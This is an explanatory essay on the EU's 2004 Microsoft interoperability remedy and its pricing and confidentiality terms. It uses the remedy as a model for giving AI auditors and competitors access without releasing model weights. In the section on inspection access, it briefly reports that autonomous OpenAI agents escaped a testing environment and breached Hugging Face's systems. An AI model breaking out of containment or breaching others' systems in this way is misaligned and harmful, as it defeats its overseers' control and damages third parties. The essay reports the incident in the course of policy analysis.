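# The Microsoft interoperability remedy as a model for access to AI models without release of weights

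## What is the difference between an interface, a specification and a model's weights?

The Microsoft interoperability remedy is a 2004 order from the European Commission, which enforces European Union competition law. The order, dated 24 March, required Microsoft to give makers of competing server software the documents they needed to connect their products to Windows, but not the Windows code itself. Lawmakers could try the same arrangement with artificial intelligence, where outsiders want more access to models that developers guard closely.

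### The two disputes

Sun Microsystems sold servers and an operating system for them, Solaris. It competed with Microsoft in what the European Commission called work group servers, which store an office's shared files, run its printers and check which employees may use what. These servers have to work with the office's PCs, and Microsoft's share of PC operating systems was over 90%. On 15 September 1998 Sun asked Microsoft for the "complete information" that would let Solaris support Active Directory, the Windows service that holds the records of a network's users, and COM, a Microsoft technology that lets programs use one another's components. Microsoft replied three weeks later that it had already published what Sun needed and had no plans to adapt Active Directory to Solaris. (Both letters are in the later court judgment, reproduced in Fortt (2007), *Full text*.) Sun complained to the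 Commission that December. In 2004 the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by withholding the information, and ordered it to supply it to any company that wanted to make a competing work group server system. It also fined Microsoft €497 million for this and for a separate abuse, bundling a media player with Windows. The EU's Court of First Instance (2007) upheld the fine and the order to disclose.

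The leading AI developers mostly sell the use of their models over the internet without releasing the models themselves. Auditors, outside experts who test whether a model is safe, fair or honest, want deeper access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an unresolved dispute in which companies resist such requests, citing trade secrets and privacy. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) covered the response, a letter of conditions backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. A month later, Reuters (2026), in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators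 could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. Competitors may want access for a different reason, to build products on a rival's model. Could the law require a developer to open a model's interface or documentation to auditors or competitors, while letting it keep secret how it trained the model and the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up?

### A message, the document that defines it and the code that answers it

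An interface is the agreed form in which one program sends requests to another and receives answers. When the two programs run on different computers in a network, the rules for their messages are called a protocol. For example, when an employee opens a report stored on the office server, the PC sends the server a request and the server sends back the contents. This works only if both machines use the same format.

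Microsoft now publishes the rules for this exchange. They belong to SMB2, a file-sharing protocol from a later generation of Windows than the one in dispute, but the principle is the same. The request, which Microsoft's *2.2.19 SMB2 READ Request* defines, is a string of bytes divided into fields. Four of them carry most of the meaning:

- FileId (16 bytes) identifies the file;
- Offset (8 bytes) gives the point in the file at which to start reading;
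- Length (4 bytes) gives the number of bytes to read;
- MinimumCount (4 bytes) gives the smallest number of bytes that counts as success.

The PC sets Offset to 0 and Length to 4,096 to fetch the first 4,096 bytes of the report. It then sends the same request with Offset set to 4,096 to fetch the next 4,096 bytes. Microsoft's *2.2.20 SMB2 READ Response* defines the fields of the reply, which include the position and length of the data within it.

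A competent engineer could guess some of this, but other parts are pure convention, which nobody would work out by skill alone. For example, the request begins with a field for its own size. The fixed-length fields add up to 48 bytes, but the correct value is always 49, regardless of the length of the variable part at the end.

A document of this kind is a specification. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24.03.2004* (2004) distinguishes a specification, which describes what a software product must achieve, from an implementation, which is the code that runs on the computer. Microsoft's pages on the read request don't cover how a server finds the bytes on its disk, keeps hundreds of users from interfering with each other or recovers from a fault. Each server maker has to solve those problems itself, and the code it writes to do so is its implementation.

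Programmers write an implementation as source code, which people can read. A tool called a compiler translates it into binary code, the ones and zeros that the processor executes. Many companies sell only the binary code and keep the source code to themselves, so a buyer can run the product but cannot easily see how it works.

One specification can have many implementations. The Linux kernel, the core of an open-source operating system, contains its own code for the PC's side of SMB2. Its programmers explained in a comment that they had departed from the usual Linux style and chosen names close to those in the specification, so that readers could match the two. As the European Commission observed, competing implementations may vary widely in performance and security, and their source code will in principle always differ. They are interoperable if they can exchange information and use what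 they have exchanged. Microsoft and the Commission agreed that interoperability is a matter of degree. For example, a rival's server might deliver files to a Windows PC but fail to handle its user accounts.

A company without the specification has to reverse engineer the interface. It takes the binary code of a product that already uses the interface, converts it into a form people can read, derives a specification from that and writes its own code to match. This can be slow and expensive, may run into technical barriers, and is lawful only under certain conditions. In its letter to Microsoft, Sun asked for enough information to make reverse engineering unnecessary. Sun also wanted a reference implementation, which is source code that illustrates a specification and is not meant for sale.

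The Commission's order used a narrower term, "interoperability information". The judgment that Fortt reproduced defines this as the "complete and accurate specifications" for all the protocols that Windows work group servers used to deliver file, print and user-administration services. Completeness and accuracy matter because of details like the field whose value is 49. If a document left out that field or gave its value as 48, it would look almost finished, but a rival could not use it to build a working product.

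### The same layers in an AI model

The meaning of API (application programming interface) has shifted since 2004. In the Microsoft decision, an API is the interface through which an application, such as a word processor, requests services from the operating system. For an AI model, the API is the online service through which outsiders send inputs to the model and receive its outputs.

Suppose a travel website wants to use a model to translate hotel reviews. Its software sends the developer's API a request containing the model's name, the review, an instruction to translate it and perhaps a limit on the length of the answer. The API returns the translation in a set format. The developer's public documentation lists the fields, permitted values and error messages, which is enough for the website's programmers to write their side of the exchange. Microsoft's SMB2 specification does the same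 for the read request, but it also defines what a correct answer contains, which is the 4,096 bytes requested from the file. The API documentation defines only the form of the answer, and the quality of the translation depends entirely on the model.

That quality comes mostly from the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as parameters that represent the strength of the connections in a neural network, the web of simple linked units on which current models are built. The four language models that Goyal and colleagues used in an experiment on lie detection have between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters each. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly in response to examples, until the model gives better outputs. When the travel website's request arrives, the developer's machines apply the finished weights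 to the text to calculate an answer, a step known as inference.

An AI developer also has source code, for training the model and for running it. The code for running the model can't produce useful output without the weights. Someone who had the weights and knew how they fit together could run, copy and alter the model. The developer also has a record of how it produced the weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists the settings of the training run, the data for training and later fine-tuning, the software pipeline, and the checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. With these and enough computing power, a competitor could make a similar model.

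### What counts as a trade secret

EU law has had a common definition of a trade secret since the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016). Information has to meet three requirements:

- it is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get hold of it;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
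- the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the definition follows the wording of Article 39.2 of TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property, so it is not unique to Europe.

The weights of a closed model easily qualify as a trade secret. Outsiders do not have them, and they are valuable because they are secret, since a competitor with a copy could offer the same model without paying to train it. Developers also take reasonable steps to protect them, by letting customers use a model while keeping the file. Under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for instance, vetted organisations use the company's cybersecurity models to find and fix software flaws but, according to The Next Web, do not receive the weights. Developers have good reason to be careful because, as Anthropic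 pointed out in a July 2026 statement, nobody can withdraw weights once they are released, and it is very difficult to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use. Anthropic has a commercial interest in closed models, but its point about withdrawal is hard to dispute.

Training methods are a little less clear-cut, because researchers publish a good deal about how to train models. But under the directive, information can be secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components" even if every component is familiar, so a training recipe made of well-known ingredients can still qualify. Developers treat such information as valuable. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes companies becoming more restrictive about their data and model architectures to keep a competitive advantage.

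Published API documentation fails the first requirement for a trade secret because anyone can read it. So do the weights of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The requirement depends on whether the owner has kept the information secret, not on what type of information it is. An unpublished specification can therefore be a trade secret too, and Microsoft had not published the protocol specifications that the Commission wanted it to disclose.

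### Three kinds of access

"Access" can mean a right to documents, a right to use a running system or a right to look inside one, and people who demand it do not always specify which they mean.

| Kind of access | What the outsider gets | Who typically wants it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification access | Documents that allow a compatible product to be built | Makers of competing or complementary products | The rules of the interface, without code or weights |
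| Service access | Use of a running system, such as a model behind an API | Companies building on a model, including competitors; researchers who test its behaviour | Outputs, and whatever an outsider can infer from them |
| Inspection access | A view of internals or records, under confidentiality | Auditors, regulators and investigators of incidents | Some or all of the secret material, to a few people who may use it only for checking |

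A company with a specification builds its own product and runs it on its own machines, while a company with service access depends on the owner, who can change the system, switch it off or raise the price. Service access can also reveal more than the owner intends, because outsiders can use an API to infer a model's characteristics or to distil it by training another model on its outputs. Inspection reveals the most, but to the fewest people, and its result should be a finding about the system, not a rival product.

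*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside auditors' access to the most advanced systems as often limited to an API and dependent on the developer's discretion. Specialists call this black-box access, meaning that the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access, as described in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the full internals, including the weights.

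The terms for levels of access are not settled. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses "grey-box" for access to the logs and instructions of a system in use, but not to the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with training data, source code and documentation. An auditor could have all of these without access to the weights.

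Inspection can be very narrow in practice. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues recount that in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

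Microsoft's rivals received specification access. The Commission also planned for an independent monitoring trustee to have access to Microsoft's source code to check compliance, but competitors would not have seen the code. Most proposals for AI concern service access or inspection access. Evaluators who work inside a developer's offices have inspection access, and members of Project Glasswing have service access. Specification access is less needed, at least for public APIs, because competitors can usually find out how to format a request to a model on the developer's website.

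## What did Microsoft have to disclose, at what price and under what confidentiality?

Microsoft's duties to its rivals were in Article 5 of the decision of 24 March 2004. The article is less than a page long, and the European Commission quoted it in full when it ruled on Microsoft's prices in February 2008. Counting from the day it received the 2004 decision, Microsoft had to:

- tell the Commission within 60 days, in detail, how it planned to comply and what licence terms it would offer;
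- make the interoperability information available within 120 days to any company with an interest in developing and distributing work group server operating systems, and allow it to use the information for that purpose on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms;
- set up an evaluation mechanism within 120 days, so that a company could find out what the information covered, and on what terms, before it took a licence;
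- report to the Commission within 120 days on what it had done;
- keep the information up to date.

Reasonable and non-discriminatory terms are licence terms that neither defeat the purpose of access nor favour some licensees over others. Article 5 set no price and included no model contract. Microsoft drafted the licences and redrafted them after the Commission objected. The 120-day deadline passed in the summer of 2004, but Microsoft did not offer terms that satisfied the Commission until October 2007.

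### Which protocols, and for whom

The definition of interoperability information covered the protocols for opening files and printing, as well as those of Active Directory, of domain controllers (the servers that check who is logging in) and of Group Policy, which administrators use to apply the same settings to many PCs. It also covered messages between servers. For example, when an administrator adds a new employee on one server, that server has to pass the record to the others, and a rival's server can join in only if its developers know the protocol. Microsoft's 2001 settlement of a US antitrust case had also required it to license protocols, but only those between PCs and servers.

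The decision named three server products, Windows NT Server 4.0, Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 Standard Edition, together with their updates and successors, so Microsoft couldn't escape the order by releasing a new version. According to the official summary, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 May 2004* (2007) (the title gives the wrong month), Microsoft also had to disclose new protocols as soon as it had a working and sufficiently stable implementation in its own products. Without this rule, Microsoft could have delayed publishing each specification until it had already won the customers with its own server.

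Customers and researchers had no claim under Article 5, because they did not plan to compete in work group servers. The Commission also barred Microsoft from limiting the types of product in which a licensee could use the specifications if the limit would discourage competition or unnecessarily restrain innovation. Microsoft's future terms had to be predictable enough for a company to plan around.

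The Court of First Instance (2007) described a three-stage procedure. Microsoft first had to draw up the specifications and create the evaluation mechanism. It then had to let interested companies examine the information, so that they could judge what it was worth to their business. Finally, it had to give any company that wanted all or part of the information access to it and authorise its use. The court accepted that conditions could vary between licensees, for example with the amount of information a company wanted or the type of product it planned to make.

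A first stage was needed even though Microsoft's own servers already used the protocols, because a company can have working code without a document that explains it to outsiders.

In the second stage, companies could examine the documents only briefly. In September and October 2005 Sun, Oracle, Novell and IBM each signed a three-day evaluation agreement and examined the documents on site. Microsoft extended the period to four days in November 2006, and IBM, Oracle and Sun carried out evaluations that December. According to the European Commission, IBM complained that it had time to review only a sample of the material Microsoft had supplied to justify its prices, and Sun could not examine all of it in depth either. A few days may be enough to see which protocols a set of documents covers, but checking whether the documents are complete is much harder in that time.

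### The source code stayed secret

The European Commission found that technical documentation would have given Sun what it needed, so it did not order Microsoft to disclose the Windows source code. The Court of First Instance added that the remedy did not allow competitors to copy Microsoft's products and was not intended to.

The Commission took this limit from two earlier models. In 1984 IBM undertook to disclose interface specifications to competitors, and the Commission suspended a case it had opened against IBM in the 1970s. The second model was the Software Directive of 1991, an EU law that restricts copyright in software to allow interoperability. The directive applies to every software company, dominant or not, but it only removes a legal obstacle to reverse engineering. IBM's undertaking was the closer precedent because IBM had promised to supply information. Microsoft accepted that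 both models were useful guidance, and the court found no substantial difference between IBM's commitment and what Microsoft had to do.

A licensee still had most of the work ahead of it. The monitoring trustee estimated that implementing the documentation would take 300 engineers three years. He said that writing an implementation from a specification took years of one person's time, whereas porting, which means adapting existing source code to run on a different operating system, might take months or even days.

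Microsoft offered licensees the chance to read some of its source code, but not to use it in their products. The order did not require this, and the European Commission thought it was of limited use. Source code shows what a program does, but not which parts of that behaviour other machines depend on. For example, a programmer who came across the SMB2 field that is always 49 could not tell from Microsoft's code alone whether a different number would also work, whereas a good specification would state this in a sentence.

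### A price without strategic value

Microsoft could charge for the information, but not for its strategic value, which is the part of a price that reflects the owner's market power rather than the worth of the technology. A company that cannot sell servers without knowing about the 49 in that same field might pay a great deal to find out, even though 49 is technically no better than 48. The knowledge is valuable because nearly every office PC runs Windows, so if Microsoft had charged for that value, it would have been charging rivals for the dominance that made the order necessary.

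Microsoft's consultants, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), defined strategic value as the difference between what a dominant firm can charge and what a firm without dominance could charge. They pointed out that removing strategic value does not necessarily bring the price to zero. But nobody can observe the price a firm without dominance would charge, because no version of Microsoft without a dominant position was selling these protocols.

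In May 2005 Microsoft and the Commission negotiated a set of pricing principles to deal with this. A price was appropriate if it let a licensee implement the protocols "in a commercially practicable manner" and reflected their value without the strategic part. To assess that value, the trustee would consider:

- whether Microsoft had created the protocols or taken them from a public standard;
- whether Microsoft's own creations were innovative;
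- what comparable technologies cost in the market, again leaving out any value that came from dominance.

The price was also capped at the extra income a licensee was likely to earn from the specifications, excluding strategic value. Microsoft later argued that the pricing principles were only for settling disputes with individual licensees, so the Commission could not use them to judge its prices in general. The Commission rejected this argument. Microsoft had promised in its licences that it had applied the principles in good faith, and if the trustee found that Microsoft had not, a licensee could ultimately go to the High Court in London to enforce that finding.

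### How innovative were the protocols?

By the summer of 2006 Microsoft's programme covered 62 protocols. Microsoft said that 32 of them contained patented innovations and another 19 contained unpatented ones, and it conceded that the other 11 were not innovative. The European Commission presumed that a technology with a valid patent was innovative, so it concentrated on the technologies without one. Microsoft claimed that 173 of these, across all the protocols, were innovative.

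The test, borrowed from patent law, required a technology to be new and not obvious to a skilled engineer. The trustee reviewed Microsoft's claims, and a consultancy called TAEUS separately checked 21 technologies from three groups of protocols, two of which were in Microsoft's most expensive category. For each technology, they looked at the problem it solved, when Microsoft first used it, what already existed and where it appeared in the documentation.

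Microsoft claimed as an innovation the way Active Directory works out the most efficient routes for copying records between servers. It introduced this in 1999, but the trustee found that the mathematical problem was among the best studied in computer science and that Microsoft had solved it with a known algorithm. Another claim covered giving each server a permanent identifier that survives a change of name, which research systems at Carnegie Mellon University and Xerox had already done. According to the trustee, Microsoft also claimed "deleting a row from a database" as an innovation.

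The Commission accepted seven of the 173 claims and rejected the rest. The seven included file staging, a technique used when servers copy files to one another, and a method of resisting denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a machine with requests.

Microsoft objected, correctly, that trade secrets can be extremely valuable even if they would not qualify for a patent, and the Commission did not deny this. A secret's value is usually judged by what others will pay for it, but here rivals had no alternative, so their willingness to pay was weak evidence of the technology's quality. The Commission used novelty and non-obviousness to identify knowledge that a licensee could not have obtained without Microsoft. It considered anything else to be worth a negligible amount, however useful it was for connecting to Windows.

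Microsoft also wanted credit for small improvements and for clever combinations of known techniques. Its own expert, the computer scientist Anthony Finkelstein, partly undermined this argument. He wrote that experienced engineers mostly reuse and improve existing solutions, turning to wholly new technology only when they cannot avoid it, and that Microsoft had worked this way. The Commission took this as confirmation that most of the protocols came from ordinary skill. Licensees received only a description of how to communicate with Microsoft's software and had to redo the equivalent work themselves, so paying nothing for Microsoft's sound, conservative engineering was less harsh than it may seem.

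### What comparable technologies cost

The Commission read the market evidence as supporting the same conclusion. Sun had published the specification of NFS, its protocol for sharing files over a network, free of charge. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed Kerberos, a protocol for proving a user's identity. It was also free, and Microsoft used an extended version of it. Microsoft itself had released the specification of CIFS, an earlier file-sharing protocol, in 1997.

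PwC proposed different comparisons. It searched licensing databases and found 11 transactions it considered similar, including two licences from IBM, one of which carried royalties of 10 to 11%. But the IBM licences included the right to use IBM's code, which saves the licensee much of the implementation work. PwC also relied on licences from the US settlement programme, whose standard royalty was 4% of net revenue. The European Commission did not accept these rates as market prices, because Microsoft had set them under close scrutiny by the US authorities.

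Microsoft and the Commission disagreed about whether the free protocols of standards bodies, the organisations in which companies agree on common protocols, were a good guide to a fair price. Microsoft argued that companies which give technology to these bodies get something in return, such as licences from other members or a larger market for their products, whereas it would get none of these benefits. The Commission replied that Microsoft did not need them only because its protocols had already become the standard. It said the right comparison was with a company that still had to persuade others to adopt its technology, and such companies often publish their specifications free. The Commission did not claim that every protocol should be free, and standards bodies often allow reasonable royalties.

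Microsoft also defended its prices as reasonable by pointing out that some companies had taken licences at them. That would be good evidence in an ordinary market, but here a company might accept an excessive price to avoid losing its customers.

Microsoft challenged the pricing decision in Case T-167/08. In June 2012 the General Court (formerly the Court of First Instance) upheld the Commission's approach. The judges accepted that testing for innovation was a suitable way to separate a technology's own value from its strategic value, and Microsoft failed to overturn the finding on the 166 technologies.

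### From a percentage to €10,000

Microsoft lowered its prices in stages. In August 2006 it cut its list royalties by at least 30% from their October 2005 level. In March 2007, after the Commission had sent formal objections, Microsoft asked it to name the exact rates that would comply. The Commission declined. Microsoft had to set a price, and the Commission would then decide whether it was reasonable. The Commission thus avoided setting rates itself, but rivals had to wait while Microsoft made one offer after another.

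On 21 May 2007 Microsoft introduced much lower rates for products distributed in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A company that wanted all the protocols could now choose between three main licences:

- 1% of net revenue for the documentation and the patents;
- 0.7% for the patents alone;
- 0.5% for the documentation alone.

Net revenue meant the licensee's income from products that used the protocols, including any services customers had to buy with them, not the whole company's turnover. The old rates still applied outside the EEA, where the documentation alone cost 2.98% of net revenue.

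Under new terms from 22 October 2007, a company could get the documentation and the right to use it for a single payment of €10,000. A separate patent licence cost 0.4% of worldwide net revenue. Alternatively, a licensee could pay 0.25% on its revenue in the EEA and 3.87% on the rest, which is cheaper only if the EEA accounts for more than about 96% of its revenue.

The table shows the price of the documentation alone, for all the protocols, under the two schemes the European Commission described in its pricing decision. The figures are for a company that earns €50 million a year in net revenue from its servers.

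| Where the company earns its €50 million | Terms of 21 May 2007, every year | Terms of 22 October 2007, once |
|---|---|---|
| All in the EEA | €250,000 | €10,000 |
| Half in the EEA, half elsewhere | €870,000 | €10,000 |
| All outside the EEA | €1,490,000 | €10,000 |

The May figures leave out the minimum and maximum charges per server. In the EEA these were $3 and $55.60, so they would change the result only if the company earned less than $600 or more than $11,120 per server. A company selling only in the EEA would have paid €1.25 million over five years under the May terms, 125 times the October fee. A company with half its sales elsewhere would have paid €4.35 million.

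If the company also wanted the patents, it would pay Microsoft another €200,000 a year at the worldwide rate of October 2007. For most commercial licensees, the patents therefore cost far more than the €10,000 fee. The Commission did not object to that fee, but its decision covered only unpatented technology and did not rule on whether the patent royalties were reasonable. It fined Microsoft €899 million for the earlier prices, as EUbusiness (2008) reported on 27 February.

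### Confidential documents and open code

The flat fee mattered most for Samba, a free program that lets servers running Linux and other systems share files and printers with Windows PCs. Samba's developers publish it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which entitles everyone who receives the program to get its source code and to pass the program on without further restrictions. A per-copy royalty is unworkable under such a licence because nobody controls or counts the copies.

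Confidentiality was a further obstacle. In May 2005 Microsoft was willing to let licensees distribute products alongside open-source software, but not to let them publish source code that revealed its specifications. On those terms, a Samba developer who used the documents could not have published the resulting code. The Commission believed that it could not force Microsoft to make the documents public. Andrew Tridgell, who created Samba and led the negotiations for its developers, describes in *The PFIF Agreement* (2007) how the two sides worked around this problem.

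The Commission and Microsoft had already agreed in principle that the documents would remain confidential but free software projects could publish code written from them. Microsoft's first draft, in October 2007, alarmed the developers, and reaching an agreement they could sign took several weeks, eight drafts and about 50 changes. The Software Freedom Law Center, a legal organisation for free software projects, created a non-profit, the Protocol Freedom Information Foundation, to be the licensee. The foundation signed the agreement, under which it paid the €10,000, on 20 December 2007.

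Individual developers then joined as subcontractors of the foundation. Each had to accept non-disclosure terms before reading the documents, but could use the documents to write code and publish it under the GPL. Neither the developers nor the companies that sold products containing Samba owed Microsoft a royalty under the agreement. Developers from other free software projects could join in the same way, without another fee.

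The agreement had to keep Microsoft's documents secret while letting Samba publish its code. A strict confidentiality clause might have prohibited the comments programmers write to explain their code and the notes they often add to each change, so the agreement expressly allowed Samba's existing practice. Code for a protocol also tends to resemble the specification, since it has to reproduce the same structures. Microsoft acknowledged this and agreed not to treat the resemblance as copyright infringement. Samba's developers could continue to distribute what they already knew about the protocols, even if the same facts appeared in Microsoft's documents. Licensees could also discuss the protocols with one another on a mailing list and at testing events.

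Tridgell also wanted developers to be able to end their confidentiality obligations. The terms would stop binding a developer three months after they gave up access to the documents. He considered this essential for anyone who might change jobs, because employers often ask candidates which non-disclosure agreements bind them. It was a considerable concession for the owner of a trade secret, because a former subcontractor could then use whatever they remembered.

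The foundation did not buy a patent licence, which would have brought back royalties on each copy. Samba's developers had long studied patents to avoid infringing them, but could never be sure that they had found all the relevant ones. Microsoft now had to provide a list of the patents it believed were relevant and keep it current. The developers only had to work around the patents on the list, because Microsoft promised not to enforce any others against software that implemented the protocols from the documents. Samba (2007) emphasised that this promise protected third parties as well as the developers who had signed. Microsoft could add new patents to the list, but only after giving the foundation plenty of warning. Tridgell did not regard this as a complete solution, and had hoped that the Commission would make Microsoft license all its patents for a single flat fee.

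The arrangement protected the documents better than the information in them. Anyone could read Samba's published code and learn the order of the fields in a message or the value a field had to contain. Over time, little would remain secret except Microsoft's own wording and the protocols that nobody had yet implemented in published code.

On 21 February 2008 Microsoft announced that it would publish more than 30,000 pages of documentation on Windows protocols, including documents it had previously licensed as trade secrets under the European and US programmes. Anyone could read them on Microsoft's website without signing an agreement or paying a fee, but companies that sold products using Microsoft's patented technology still needed a patent licence.

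## Why did secrecy not excuse Microsoft's refusal?

Microsoft challenged the order in court on 7 June 2004. It argued that patents, copyright and secrecy protected the protocols, and that even a dominant company may keep its technology to itself. Under European law, a dominant company can normally refuse to license its intellectual property, even to a rival willing to pay a reasonable price. But there are exceptions, and the Court of First Instance (2007) held that Microsoft's refusal fell within them.

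### When a dominant company has to share

The EU treaties prohibit companies from abusing a dominant position, then under Article 82 of the EC Treaty and now under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A refusal to supply can be an abuse. In 1974 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against a company that had stopped selling a raw material to a customer because the company wanted to make the finished product itself.

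The court has been more cautious about intellectual property. In 1988 it held that Volvo's refusal to license its registered design for car body panels could not in itself be an abuse, because the right to stop others making the panels was the whole substance of the design right. An abuse required further conduct, such as arbitrarily refusing to sell spare parts to independent repairers.

In the *Magill* case, decided in 1995, three broadcasters in Ireland and Northern Ireland each published a weekly guide to their own programmes and used their copyright in the listings to stop anyone publishing a combined guide. Viewers who wanted to compare programmes had to buy all three. The Commission ordered the broadcasters to license their listings. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, the broadcasters denied that the Commission had the power to do this, but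 the Court of Justice held that compulsory licensing was necessary to end the abuse.

*Magill* left some doubt about how far the exception went. The European Court of Justice clarified the conditions in *IMS Health* (2004), five weeks after the Commission's Microsoft decision. IMS sold data on drug sales in Germany, using a map that divided the country into 1,860 areas called bricks. It gave the map away to pharmacies and doctors' surgeries, and drug companies built their own systems around it. A competitor tried to sell data using a different map of 2,201 areas, but potential customers were reluctant, so it switched to a map much like IMS's. IMS sued for copyright infringement. The Court of Justice set out when IMS would have to grant a licence and left the German court to decide whether the facts met the conditions.

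The Court of First Instance drew on these cases for its test in the Microsoft case. A refusal to license can be an abuse if:

- the product or service is indispensable to an activity in a neighbouring market;
- the refusal is liable to exclude all effective competition in that market;
- the refusal keeps a new product that consumers might want from reaching the market;
- the dominant company has no objective justification.

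The Commission argued that it was not limited to this list and could consider all the circumstances, including the importance EU legislation gives to interoperability, Microsoft's use of its power over PCs to take over the market for servers, and the fact that Microsoft had supplied similar information before. The court applied the list first and found every condition met, so it did not have to decide whether the Commission's other reasons would have been enough.

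The court assumed, without deciding, that Microsoft's trade secrets were equivalent to intellectual property rights. It left open whether patents or copyright covered the protocols, and whether a trade secret deserves as much protection as a patent. The Commission had argued that it does not, because a secret exists only through a company's own decision and national laws usually protect it less. The assumption gave Microsoft the benefit of the strictest test, but because it was only an assumption, the judgment is not authority for treating trade secrets and intellectual property rights alike.

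On complex economic questions, the court asked only whether the Commission had made a manifest error. It therefore upheld some of the findings described below without deciding whether it would have reached them itself.

### Could rivals manage without the specifications?

Under *IMS Health*, something is indispensable only if no alternative exists, not even a "less advantageous" one, and creating one would be impossible or unreasonably difficult. If the obstacle is cost, creating the alternative must be uneconomic even for a company operating on a scale comparable to the dominant company's.

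The Commission concluded that, to stay in the market, a rival needed its server to work with Windows on an equal footing with Microsoft's own servers, and so be able to act as a domain controller. It then asked whether rivals could achieve this without the specifications. Microsoft proposed five other methods, including standard internet protocols, extra code on the PC or the server, and a server that would bridge two sets of protocols, but admitted that none of them reached the level the Commission required. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether rivals needed an equal footing.

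Evidence from customers contradicted Microsoft's claim that they did not choose servers for their interoperability with Windows. Of 61 organisations that had adopted Active Directory or decided to, 52 told the Commission that they had done so partly because it worked better with Windows PCs or because their applications required it. Only 17 mentioned its maturity, its support for standards or its integration with web services.

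Microsoft's own evidence also counted against it. It had submitted surveys by the consultancy Mercer, including one that asked IT executives to rate four server systems on 13 factors. The table gives the average marks for three of them. NetWare was Novell's system, and UNIX is a family of systems that includes Sun's Solaris.

| Factor | Windows | UNIX | NetWare | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and availability | 3.63 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.10 |
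| Built-in security | 3.14 | 4.09 | 3.82 | 3.73 |
| Interoperability with Windows PCs | 4.87 | 3.29 | 3.78 | 3.43 |

Windows had the lowest marks for reliability and security but the highest for interoperability. The Court of First Instance concluded that Microsoft's growing lead came less from the merits of its product than from its advantage in interoperability.

Part of the survey favored Microsoft. When Mercer asked about relative importance, reliability received a weight of 34% and interoperability, in second place, only 9%. The court replied that buyers may blame a rival's server for being slow or insecure when the real cause is poor interoperability with Windows. Its two examples make this explanation plausible but don't show how common the mistake was.

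### Was competition disappearing?

Microsoft argued that the Commission had to show that competition was almost certain to end, not just at risk of ending. The court dismissed this as a quarrel about terminology. If the Commission had to wait until rivals had almost gone, it could no longer protect the competition that remained. Waiting was especially dangerous here because of network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. As more offices ran Windows servers, more technicians learned to maintain them, which gave other offices another reason to choose Windows.

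Microsoft's share of operating systems for servers costing under $25,000 rose from 25.4% of units in 1996 to 64.9% in 2002. Some of this growth may have come before Sun's letter of September 1998, so the refusal may not explain all of it. But Microsoft continued to gain after it launched Windows 2000, when rivals' interoperability problems became much worse. Novell had used reverse engineering to build a product that managed networks running the earlier Windows NT, but it did not work with Windows 2000 Server. In file and print sharing, Novell's NetWare fell from 33.3% of units in 2000 to 23.6% in 2002.

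Microsoft pointed to Linux as evidence that a newcomer could succeed without the specifications. In the Commission's survey, however, servers running Linux and Samba provided file and print services to fewer than 70,000 of more than 1.2 million PCs. The market research firm IDC predicted that Linux's share would double between 2003 and 2008, but the court accepted the Commission's view that Linux would take this share mainly from NetWare and Microsoft's other rivals. A few competitors surviving in niches did not amount to effective competition.

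### A new product or a better one?

The new-product condition was the hardest for the Commission to meet. UNCTAD (2020), the United Nations trade and development body, says the condition balances the owner's rights against free competition by requiring the licensee to intend to offer something the owner does not. The condition was easy to meet in *Magill* because nobody published a complete television guide. But Microsoft already sold work group servers, and so did Sun and Novell. Microsoft said that the Commission had not identified any new product that its rivals would make, or any demand for one.

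The court relied on Article 82(b) of the treaty, which prohibits a dominant company from limiting "production, markets or technical development" to the prejudice of consumers. It reasoned that a refusal can harm consumers by holding back technical development, not only by preventing a new product. It was therefore enough that Microsoft's refusal discouraged rivals from developing servers with innovative features. A customer might prefer a rival's more secure server but still buy Microsoft's because it worked properly with the office PCs.

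The court pointed to what rivals had done when they had more information. In the 1990s Microsoft had licensed some Windows source code to AT&T, which used it to make software that let UNIX servers manage Windows NT networks. Sun built a product called PC NetLink on AT&T's software and advertised the features it added to Windows networks. Novell promoted its own product for Windows NT similarly. These examples suggest that rivals would have used the specifications to improve their products, but they do not show a product as distinct from Microsoft's as a complete television guide was from a single broadcaster's.

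### Microsoft's argument from secrecy

Once the other conditions were met, Microsoft needed an objective justification for its refusal. It first relied on its intellectual property rights. The court rejected this argument because the exception exists to make owners of such rights grant licences in some cases, and it could never apply if ownership justified a refusal.

In its reply to the Commission's defence, Microsoft added that the technology was secret, of great value to licensees and highly innovative. The court gave three answers to the points about secrecy and value.

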